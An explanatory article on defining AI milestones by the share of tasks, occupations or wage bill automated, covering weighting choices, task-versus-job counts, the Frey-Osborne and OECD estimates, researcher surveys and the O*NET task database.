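# Defining AI milestones by the share of tasks or of the wage bill automated

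## What an automation-share milestone says

An automation-share milestone is the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) can do, or does, a stated fraction of some body of work. Forecasters use these milestones to put dates on AI progress, economists use them to describe scenarios, and at least one AI company has used one to define its goal. The body of work may be all paid work in the world, or only the jobs people can do from home on a computer.

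Three recent publications use milestones of this kind. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and gives a 50% chance of it by 2034. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, describes an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In *AI Timelines*, three forecasters estimated how many years it would take before 99% of currently fully remote jobs are automatable. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Ege Erdil's 40.

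A reader can't tell from these sentences alone what the fractions are fractions of. Ninety percent of knowledge work jobs could mean nine in ten occupations or nine in ten of the people who hold such jobs, and these differ a lot because some occupations employ millions of people and others a few hundred. It is also unclear how to count a job when AI can do most of it but not all. Half of today's cognitive work might be half of the different things people do, half of the hours they spend, or half of the pay they earn. Korinek and colleagues have a model that must specify which, but people quote the headline figure without the model. For the remote jobs, "automatable" might mean that some system can do the work, whatever it costs, or that an employer would save money by switching. A tenfold gap between two forecasters could reflect different views about AI, different readings of "automatable",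 or both.

### Tasks, occupations and the wage bill

A task is a unit of work that produces some output, such as checking an invoice. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, checks invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. The wage bill is the total pay earned by all workers in the economy or sector under discussion. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, takes world output to be about $100 trillion a year, about half of which pays for human labor, so work worth 20% of that wage bill is worth about $10 trillion a year.

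Economists' older models had a production function for the whole economy, and new technology made skilled or unskilled workers more productive at everything they did. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) traces the task-based alternative to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which growth comes from innovations that move product lines from labor to capital. The paper uses the example of a smartphone. Producing one involves designing it, making the chip, battery and screen, assembling the parts, keeping the inventory, and shipping and selling the phone. Each task needs a worker or a machine, and the choice can change. For example, craft workers, low-skilled workers, robots, or people working alongside computerized equipment can all do the assembly.

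Acemoglu and colleagues define automation as equipment or software taking over a task that people used to do. Giving a worker a better drill doesn't count, since the worker still does the drilling. Technology can also create new tasks for people, which has the opposite effect, raising wages and labor's share of national income. Across 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues found that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. The share of tasks that machines do is a quantity in the equations economists use in this tradition, which is a large part of why AI forecasters have borrowed it.

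### The general formula

Suppose someone has written down a list of n tasks. Give each task a weight w, for how much it matters, and an indicator a, which is 1 if AI automates the task, 0 if it does not, and something in between for partial automation. Then:

share = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to settle and can change the result a lot. In an invented example, an accounts office has 40 hours of paid work a week, and AI can do one of its four tasks.

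| Task | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Pay per week | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 24 | $20 | $480 | Yes |
| Answering suppliers' questions | 6 | $20 | $120 | No |
| Preparing the monthly accounts | 5 | $40 | $200 | No |
| Negotiating contracts in person | 5 | $80 | $400 | No |

Even when people agree on which tasks AI can do, the automated share depends on how the tasks are weighted. If every task has the same weight, the share is one in four, or 25%. If tasks are weighted by hours, it is 24 out of 40, or 60%. If they are weighted by pay, it is $480 out of $1,200, or 40%.

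The share also depends on the unit counted. Suppose a clerk does the first two tasks and a manager does the other two. Someone who counts whole jobs will report that AI can do none of the office's work, because each job includes at least one task that still needs a person.

A milestone also depends on its task universe, the full list of tasks that forms the denominator. An analyst interested only in desk work would exclude the contract negotiations. The pay-weighted share would then rise from 40% to 60%, because removing the best-paid task, which is not automated, shrinks only the denominator.

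The share also depends on the criterion for scoring a task 1 rather than 0. Suppose AI drafts the clerk's replies to suppliers and halves the time they take. Under a strict test, the hours-weighted share stays at 60% because the clerk still does the task. The share rises to 67.5% if the task gets half credit, and to 75% if any worthwhile time saving is enough. Published studies use different criteria too. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) started from 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, and used the language model GPT-4 to identify those where such a model could save at least 10% of the time. That left 11,768 tasks, or 62.6%. Earlier work required a 50% saving, which fewer tasks meet. Neither threshold measures how many tasks AI could take over completely.

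The last choice is the baseline year, the year whose tasks and weights form the denominator. Suppose the office buys the software, so that people now work 16 hours a week and never check an invoice. AI does 60% of the hours on the original task list but none of the hours on a list of what people in the office do now, because the automated task has dropped off. A share with a fixed baseline can rise to 100%, while one with a regularly updated baseline may stay low however much is automated, because automated tasks keep leaving the denominator. The words "today's" and "currently" in the opening examples are there to fix the baseline, but they only work if the reader knows when they were written.

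### Could do or does, all work or cognitive work

One ambiguity in an automation-share milestone is whether it measures what AI could do or what it does. *My AI Opinions* usefully distinguishes the two by defining a "diffusion gap", the time from AI that could do 90% of knowledge work jobs to AI that does half of them. The essay gives a 25% chance that this gap is less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is less than 10, so by its estimates AI could reach the first milestone a decade before the second.

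In 2026, AI is still used for much less than it can do. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly, but that most firms either did not use AI or did not use it very intensively. Their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, rests mostly on analysis finished in June.

The other ambiguity is whether the denominator includes all work or only cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues' abstract describes an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported the same scenario as AI performing nearly a third of the economy's work. The two figures are consistent if AI does no physical work in the scenario and cognitive work makes up roughly two thirds of the total, but a reader who saw them separately could easily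 mistake them for rival forecasts.

Definitions of "cognitive" work vary. The research group Epoch AI studied the effects of automating only remote work, meaning work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. It chose this limit because progress in robotics has lagged, so AI may automate much knowledge work before it reaches physical jobs. Davidson uses a much broader definition, which includes any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. Nearly every job includes some cognitive work under his definition. For example, he counts the part of a plumber's job that involves making sense of what the plumber sees, while Epoch AI's definition excludes the job entirely.

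### Where the idea came from

The best-known statement of this kind, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, gives no number. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" presumably means more than half, and "economically valuable" suggests weighting by money. OpenAI gave no unit, list of tasks or year, and people have since argued over what the wording implies once the economy changes. "Outperform" does suggest a criterion, and a demanding one, since an AI that merely equalled a competent worker would fail it. The phrase has lost some standing at OpenAI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published that April put less weight on AGI than the charter had.

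Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) introduced actual percentages with a survey described in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In the summer of 2018 they questioned people attending three AI conferences and got 164 complete responses. They asked about "human tasks", defined as all the unique tasks that humans currently do for pay, and deliberately avoided AGI and related terms. They told respondents to distinguish tasks from jobs, since AI might do half of what a lawyer typically does without replacing the lawyer. The median respondent thought that AI could already feasibly complete 21.5% of human tasks, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

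Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do given shares of tasks at least as well as a typical human. For a collection of separate, specialized systems, the median date for an even chance was 10 years away for 50% of tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about a single system able to do 90% of tasks, the median rose to 32.5 years. The same percentage can therefore describe a thousand narrow tools or one general system, which would affect people's lives very differently.

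Respondents had no list of tasks to work from, so their estimates of the present share covered the whole range of possible answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves thought the figures had minimal value for quantitative forecasting. Taken literally, "unique tasks" means that a task done by ten people counts as much as one done by ten million, though probably few respondents read it that way. The survey later appeared in a journal as *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), a title about what happens to workers, though the questions were about what AI could feasibly do.

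In 2023, five years after the 21.5% figure, Davidson suggested that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020 and required that switching to AI be profitable and feasible within a year, with enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. This stricter criterion probably explains most of the gap between the two figures, since AI had not got worse in between. Davidson also supported his estimate by comparing 1% of the world's annual pay for labor, about $0.5 trillion, with valuations of the AI market, which were $100 billion at most. That comparison is open to question, because sales depend on how much AI people use, which can lag behind what it could do.

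In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Tobias Baumann proposes measuring "takeoff", the transition to a world with powerful AI, by how long autonomous AI systems take to go from 10% of global economic activity to 90%. Comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% shows whether the change is speeding up. Others often date the start of takeoff from "human-level" AI, but Baumann objects that there may be no such moment. Machines were already superhuman at chess and Go while lacking common sense. If their strengths stay that uneven, an AI that has caught up with people in its weakest subject will be far ahead of them in most others, so human-level AI would mark the end of the transition, not its beginning. Baumann's measure doesn't require a definition of intelligence, and it works whether powerful AI is one machine or many services.

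Baumann's fraction differs from the survey's. It is a share of what the economy produces at the time, not of a fixed list of old tasks. He notes that AI could therefore come to account for much of the economy mostly by doing new things that humans cannot do profitably, and the share would then rise without anyone necessarily losing a job. He also excludes ordinary software, and suggests that if people hold back from deploying capable AI, one should ask what fraction it could take over.

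Economists have a more practical reason to like this kind of milestone, which is that they can plug a fraction of tasks straight into their existing models. Davidson cites this as an advantage when he measures takeoff from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. Anthropic has put Korinek and colleagues' model online at *What will our economic future look like?*, where visitors enter their own assumptions about AI's capabilities and see the resulting economy. But economists can plug in a loosely defined fraction as easily as a careful one. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula to forecast AI's effect on productivity and reached very different conclusions. The MIT Stone Center, in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, attributes the difference to their input assumptions.

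Forecasting sites now routinely ask for such fractions, and the answers for a single year can be far apart. Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* asked about replacement in 2030 by AI working end to end, and closed with a median of 9.75% from only 15 forecasters. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in the same year. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces the panel's question. Both forecasts could come true, because the first is a share of workers replaced by AI and the second is a share of hours in which AI helps.

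A further market on Manifold, a betting site, avoids nearly all the vagueness. Bettors predict the year in which AI will first reach 80% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of projects that professional freelancers had completed. Every project counts equally, and AI passes one if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the human's. Anyone can check the result on a public leaderboard. But the denominator is a collection of freelance projects, and 80% of those could be a much larger or much smaller fraction of all paid work in the economy.

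## Counting jobs or counting tasks

In the invented accounts office, AI could do one task in four but not a single whole job. The same can be true across an economy, and people often quote the share of tasks as if it were the share of jobs, or the reverse.

Three measures are in use. The task share is the fraction of all tasks, pooled across occupations, that AI can do. If occupation j has nⱼ tasks and AI can do a fraction aⱼ of them, the task share is Σnⱼaⱼ / Σnⱼ. The full-occupation share is the fraction of occupations in which AI can do every task (aⱼ = 1). The threshold share is the fraction of occupations in which AI can do more than a fraction x of the tasks (aⱼ > x), where the analyst picks x.

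Suppose an economy has ten occupations of ten tasks each, and AI can do 90 of the 100 tasks. The task share is 90%, but the other two measures depend on which occupations the remaining ten tasks belong to.

| Measure | One remaining task in each occupation | All ten remaining tasks in one occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Task share | 90% | 90% |
| Full-occupation share | 0% | 90% |
| Threshold share, x = 80% | 100% | 90% |
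| Threshold share, x = 90% | 0% | 90% |

When the remaining tasks are spread across all occupations, every worker still has something to do that AI can't. AI can do exactly 90% of each occupation, so the threshold share falls from 100% when x is 80% to zero when x is 90%.

The number of tasks per occupation limits how far the measures can diverge, because a task that AI can't do prevents the full automation of only one occupation. If every occupation had ten tasks and AI could do 95% of all tasks, at least half of the occupations would be fully automatable. But O*NET lists roughly 20 tasks per occupation, and with 20 tasks each, AI could do 95% of all tasks without being able to fully do any occupation. If AI could do 90% of tasks and the remaining 10% were scattered at random, about 12% of these 20-task occupations would contain none of the remaining tasks.

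Published figures use all of these measures, sometimes in combination. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports that the Job-Futuromat, a German system that rates about 4,000 occupations, puts the automation potential of tax clerks at 100% and of certified tax assistants at 80%. Both occupations pass a 70% threshold, but only tax clerks would count towards the share of occupations that are fully automatable. Studies of chat logs also often report the share of occupations that pass a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could meet that definition without being able to do all of any one of those jobs. The median expert expected AGI by 2050, assuming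 it arrives this century.

### The 47% and the 9%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization. The dispute over that estimate made the difference between counting jobs and counting tasks widely known.

Frey and Osborne started by labelling 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford University. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about.

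To extend the labels to 702 occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET variables, such as finger dexterity and persuasion. The variables covered three abilities that they expected machines to lack for some time: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. A statistical classifier learned how the labels varied with these variables and then gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 had 47% of employment in 2010, those between 0.3 and 0.7 had 19%, and the rest had 33%.

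The 47% is therefore closest to a full-occupation share, weighted by the number of workers. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could become automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", but did not estimate how many employers would automate them.

The classifier did well at predicting labels that Frey and Osborne had held back from it. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine variables, but not that they were right about the technology. The classifier also had to extrapolate from the clearest cases to less clear ones. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* lists occupations where the classifier contradicted the experts, such as restaurant servers, whom the experts had labelled as not automatable and the classifier gave a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne wanted the classifier to correct mistaken labels, so some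 disagreement was intended, but their data can't show which was right about restaurant servers.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet only 24% of these clerks worked without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the probability was 92%, yet only 4% worked without either.

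In their 2016 study, Arntz and colleagues estimated automation scores for individual workers from Frey and Osborne's scores for occupations. They did not judge whether a machine could do any particular task, although people often describe the study as a count of tasks. They matched the occupation scores to US workers in PIAAC, an international survey in which adults report what they do at work. The survey's job categories were coarse, so each worker matched several possible scores, and an algorithm repeatedly shifted weight towards the scores that best fitted that worker's answers. They then ran a regression to estimate how the score varied with people's tasks, education, income, type of employer and other characteristics, and used it to predict a score for each worker in 21 countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. In the US, 9% of workers scored 70% or more, and the average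 across the countries was also 9%.

The 9%, like the 47%, is a share of workers, not the share of tasks that machines could do. Arntz and colleagues also interpreted the scores differently. Frey and Osborne's 98% for bookkeeping clerks meant near certainty that the whole occupation was automatable, while Arntz and colleagues treated it as the degree to which a job was automatable.

A later article, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), found that the US figure fell from 38% to 9% when it allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation and kept everything else the same. The other nine points of the gap, from 47% to 38%, presumably come from using different data. The think tank Policy Network suggests that the larger fall may occur because workers specialize in parts of their profession that are hard to automate.

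Some of it may also be a statistical artifact. A regression's predictions are usually closer to the average than the scores it was fitted to. This alone would move people below the 70% cutoff for high risk, even if their tasks were no harder to automate than Frey and Osborne had thought.

### What happened to the forecast

The OECD published a revised estimate in 2018, again allowing for different tasks within occupations. Hyee's *Technological change and the labour market* reports that 14% of jobs were at high risk on average, and 10% in the US. According to a summary posted by the Center for Jobs, another 32% of jobs had a probability of automation between 50% and 70%. Lowering the cutoff for high risk from 70% to 50% would therefore have raised the OECD's headline figure from 14% to 46%, close to the estimate that started the debate.

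Hyee also describes a study of 21 countries, which found that employment grew in all of them between 2012 and 2019 and that countries with a higher estimated risk did no worse. Within countries, employment grew by 6% on average in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the less risky half. A few occupations shrank, including clerical support workers and metal and machinery workers. The risk scores therefore had some value for ranking occupations but were little use for predicting a country's total employment.

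By 2026, more than half of Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" had passed. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026). Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, also saw no significant impact from AI on the US labor market (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026).

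This counts against using the 47% as a forecast of job losses, but it doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who were estimating what machines could do. Their ranking of occupations, however, has aged badly. They expected low-paid work to be automated first and thought most managers, scientists and engineers were fairly safe, because machines lacked creativity and social intelligence. Hyee cites later research, done before ChatGPT, that found managers and science and engineering professionals among the workers most exposed to AI and cleaners among the least.

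### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI researchers also give very different forecasts for tasks and for occupations. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest published wave, from October 2023, which covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The corresponding date for every occupation was 2116. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

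The two answers have been more than 60 years apart in all three surveys, which is inconsistent if they are taken literally. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The two measures can differ widely at 90% automation, but at 100% no tasks remain that only people can do.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks included an assumption that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last. Working through hard cases may have made them more cautious. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have considered physical work only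 when answering about occupations, or may have ignored the instruction and given dates for adoption.

Answers in this survey depended heavily on the wording of the question. Half of the respondents were given years and estimated the probability of a milestone by each one, while the other half were given probabilities and estimated the corresponding years. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away in the first version and 17 years away in the second. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations, and gives a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

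The 69-year gap between the two dates is good evidence that respondents do not treat tasks and occupations as equivalent units. It gives no reason to prefer either date, or to think that automating the last job will take 69 years longer than automating the last task.

### From tasks to jobs

People draw conclusions about employment from the share of tasks AI can do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

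A simple version of the reasoning is that if AI can do 90% of a job, employers will need 90% fewer people to do it. This holds only if tasks can be separated, the need for workers falls in proportion to the tasks removed, and firms can combine the remaining tasks into fewer jobs.

The tasks in a job are harder to separate than a list of them suggests. In the model that Freund and Mann (2025) built for *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, workers have to perform all the tasks in an occupation, including the ones they are bad at. Most economists may be better at data analysis than at email, but they still have to answer their email. Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each category. A single category took up more than half of the time in only 2%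 of occupations, so automating one category would leave most occupations with at least half of their work. However, Freund and Mann assume that tasks come bundled and do not model why, so their results do not show that firms are unable to separate them.

Tasks can also affect each other's value. The economist Michael Kremer captured this in his 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of the output is the quality of every task multiplied together:

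output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If AI does nine tasks of a job at a quality of 0.99 and a person does the tenth at 0.5, the output is the product of the ten qualities, about 0.46. Making the AI perfect would raise it only to 0.5, while improving the person's work to 0.9 would raise it to 0.82. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans, 2026) describes how Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied this reasoning to automation. If a machine takes over some tasks, a worker can spend the freed time on the others and do them better, so the human part of the job may become more valuable as it gets smaller. Economists make a similar argument about the whole economy, and call the tasks that limit output weak links.

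The need for workers may not shrink in proportion either. Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Suppose lawyers spend 36 hours of a 40-hour week reviewing documents and 4 hours on strategy, and AI takes over the reviewing. The number of lawyers needed, as a fraction of the old number, is then:

0.1 × (growth in the number of cases) × (growth in hours of strategy per case)

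If the number of cases and the time lawyers spend on strategy for each case stay the same, one lawyer in ten keeps a job. If lower prices double the number of cases and lawyers spend twice as long on strategy for each, four in ten do. For employment to hold steady, the product of the two growth factors has to reach 10. If AI had automated only half of the job, it would have to reach 2. Amodei's outcome is possible, but it gets much harder as the automated share rises.

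Some jobs have survived automation by changing. Freund and Mann point out that weavers kept working in large numbers after power looms arrived, but spent more of their time fixing mechanical problems and coordinating several looms. Arntz and colleagues cite research showing that workplaces adjusted to computers mostly through changes in what people did within occupations, and less through people moving between occupations.

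Freund and Mann's model shows that automation can affect people in the same occupation very differently. Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from a long-running survey of Americans and simulated the effects of automation by language models. In the simulation, office workers who were especially good at processing information left for other jobs and lost pay. Their colleagues who were better with customers or at coordinating people stayed and earned more. The biggest gains went to people whose weakness at the automated tasks had kept them out of the occupation. An occupation can therefore survive, with higher average pay, while many of the people who were in it lose. The model can't show how many jobs survive, because it assumes that the remaining tasks expand to fill the worker's time and holds the price of each occupation's output fixed.

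Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the expert or the routine parts of a job. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the unusual cases and difficult clients remain. Fewer people are qualified to handle those, so wages may rise as employment falls. If software takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise as wages fall.

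The reply to all these arguments is that firms can redesign jobs. In the economy of ten occupations, a firm that employed one person in each could give the ten remaining tasks to a single worker and cut its staff by 90%, even though AI still could not do any whole occupation. How realistic this is depends on which tasks remain. If ten bookkeepers each have the same tenth of their job left, one of them can do it all. Combining the remaining tenth of a nurse's job with the remaining tenth of an accountant's is much harder, since few people are trained to do both.

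Redesign can also make jobs narrower. In Gans's example, a radiologist reads images and consults with physicians, while someone in a separate technical role checks the AI model. Once AI reads the images, the hospital might combine the consulting and the model checks in one job, or keep them as two specialist jobs. A study that holds occupational boundaries fixed would miss both changes. Those boundaries already vary between countries. Arntz and colleagues found 12% of workers at high risk in Austria and 6% in Korea. For most countries, the differences from the US arose mainly because people in the same occupations did different tasks, not because the countries had different mixes of occupations.

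Firms can even redesign the tasks that AI can't do. Frey and Osborne give the example of Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots that Amazon bought in 2012. Its robots found their location from barcode stickers that the company had put on the floor, so they did not need to recognize their surroundings the way a person does. Building sites are too irregular for most robots, but builders can make parts of a house in a factory, where conditions are the same every day. An analyst who asks whether a machine could do each existing task the way people do it now will miss possibilities like these.

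## The list of tasks

Measuring the share of tasks AI can do requires a list of tasks, and few researchers write their own. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effects on work in detail and found that 16 used the O*NET database. They wrote the review for the center that runs O*NET, where Lewis works, so their favorable view of the database is unsurprising. They are more critical of how researchers have used it.

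### How O*NET is built

O*NET has 1,016 occupation titles and publishes tasks for 923 of them. Its *Task Statements* has 18,838 entries in the August 2026 release. Each entry belongs to exactly one occupation, so very similar work in two occupations appears on the list twice.

Much of the information about these tasks comes from people who do the work. O*NET starts from a commercial list of about 18 million US workplaces, samples those likely to employ people in a given occupation, and then samples workers inside them. It concentrates on industries where the occupation is common and doesn't seek out rare cases, such as bricklayers who work in hospitals. It aims for 20 completed copies of each of three questionnaires but may stop recruiting at 15, so a few dozen people can represent an occupation that employs millions. For small, new or hard-to-reach occupations, O*NET instead recruits experts,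 who need five years' experience as workers, trainers or supervisors. It has relied more on experts as response rates have fallen.

According to O*NET's *Emerging Tasks*, analysts write new and revised task statements using feedback from surveyed workers, research on emerging technologies and information from professional associations. O*NET's *Task Ratings* gives the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3, and "supplemental" otherwise. None of these ratings measures how many hours a task takes.

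Chiropractors, for example, have their own title and their own list of task statements. Statement 6915 is about diagnosing patients by reviewing their medical history, questioning, observing and examining them, and interpreting x-rays. Analysts have linked it to three "detailed work activities": gathering medical information from patient histories, examining patients to assess their general condition, and diagnosing medical conditions. Unlike task statements, detailed activities can belong to many occupations. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file has 24,087 links between task statements and detailed activities.

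The 2,087 detailed activities are grouped into 332 intermediate activities, which are grouped into 41 general ones. Researchers have used every layer. Among the studies that Putka and colleagues describe, Kochhar (2023) rated the 41 general activities, while Tomlinson and colleagues matched people's conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to the 332 intermediate ones. The denominator can therefore be 41 for a "share of work activities" and nearly 19,000 for a share of tasks.

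The broader layers are easier to rate, but they lose the context of the job. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) repeats an earlier study's example, the detailed activity of executing sales or other financial transactions. A casino cashier does this by handling cash, and an online merchant does it by emailing order confirmations. A rater who sees only the activity has to guess which kind of work it refers to.

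### Where the list falls short

The statements vary a lot in how much work they cover, though each is one entry on the list. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that covers a single laboratory step, selecting banding methods for identifying pairs of chromosomes. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes the first of the 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe most of the job.

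Vague task statements may also look easier to automate. In the OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, 12 experts judged in July 2022 whether AI and robots could do 13 tasks from German and US vocational exams. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than tasks with long ones. On average the experts were 35% confident that a machine could do a manicure, which was described briefly, and 19% confident that one could do chemical waving of hair, which was described thoroughly. The OECD acknowledges that the manicure may be easier, so the ratings can't be used to measure how much the wording mattered. But the experts complained about missing details. One task was to make a 3D computer model of a part, and the description didn't specify whether the part was a cup or a car.

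Many statements also combine several activities, as in "diagnose and repair heating systems". If AI can work out why the heating has failed but can't replace the broken valve, neither yes nor no is a good answer to whether it can do the task. A rater who answers no gives AI no credit for the diagnosis. Partial credit requires a guess about how much of the task is diagnosis, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that these guesses varied between language models.

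O*NET updates its task list slowly. Its *What's New?* page reports new task ratings for 205 occupations in August 2026 and none in the three releases before that. At 205 a year, a full round of 923 occupations would take about four and a half years. The number of task statements rose by only 41 between releases 30.0 and 31.0, though additions and removals may have partly cancelled out. A separate file holds another 338 new or revised statements for future surveys, and a researcher who uses only the main file will miss the new ones. For example, O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that release 29.3 identified emerging drone tasks in 55 occupations, but surveyors and farmers had already been flying drones for years.

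Job advertisements are more current than O*NET, and some researchers use them instead. Putka and colleagues object that advertisements are partly marketing and that employers follow no common standard for what to include. A list built from advertisements would be less complete than O*NET.

A bigger complaint in their review is that most AI research is "task-centric". Psychologists who study job performance distinguish tasks from "contextual performance", the other behavior an organization depends on, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect this behavior far less than it affects tasks, so they think existing studies may have overstated how much of a job AI can do. They offer no measurements to support this prediction. They also point out that most studies rate tasks separately and add up the results, even though the tasks in a job depend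 on each other. They propose that O*NET publish 16 AI indices, four of them for contextual performance and four for whole jobs.

Even when a task is listed, its short description leaves out what workers know from experience. "Diagnose and repair heating systems" doesn't mention that a good technician recognizes a fault from having seen hundreds of others. Language models now do much of the rating, and what they have learned about occupations comes from text rather than from doing the work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga see this as a limit of their own method and give the models extra information about each occupation to compensate.

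Because O*NET samples workplaces, its list also leaves out unpaid work. Dressing children is on the list because some people are paid to do it, but O*NET doesn't survey parents who dress their own children. Work can also move from paid to unpaid. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* gives the example of one of its two authors, who used photographs and the AI model Claude to diagnose and fix household plumbing without calling a plumber. The repair became unpaid work, although a person still did it by hand.

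O*NET also describes American jobs, and the same job title can cover different tasks in another country. A farmer who works with hand tools, for example, does different things from one who drives a combine harvester. Studies of other countries often use the American task list anyway, because few countries have anything as detailed.

### Splitting, merging and starting again

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tried to split the compound statements using O*NET's own links between tasks and detailed activities. They treated each combination of a task and a detailed activity as a separate unit, which turned 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units. Three language models then rated every unit from 0 to 4 on three scales: how much judgment it takes, how physically difficult it is for a machine, and how far laws or professional rules restrict the use of AI. When the ratings differed, each model was given the others'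 reasoning and rated the unit again. The models rated diagnosing a heating fault as "purely digital" work that takes judgment, and repairing it as a simple procedure that takes hands-on work in unpredictable surroundings.

The split does not always separate thinking from physical work so neatly. The chiropractor's "diagnose medical conditions" got a physical rating of 3 out of 4, the same as examining the patient, while the heating technician's diagnosis got 0, although both diagnoses normally require someone to go and look. Splitting also gives a compound task more weight in a simple count, because it becomes several entries.

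In a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 judged 6,769 tasks to be unexposed to AI. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga counted 26.5% of these as achievable. Some of the change is because they split compound tasks, but they also assumed more capable AI and gave the raters more context, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of a better list.

Cai and colleagues reorganized the database more thoroughly by building an ontology, a formal classification in which each type of activity branches into more specific ones. They first broke O*NET's tasks into "atomic" activities, each usually a verb and an object. For example, "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" became three activities, one for each verb. They then grouped the activities by meaning, first by whether people act on information, on physical objects, or with other people and activities. The full ontology has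 39,603 activities, of which 15,989 are atomic.

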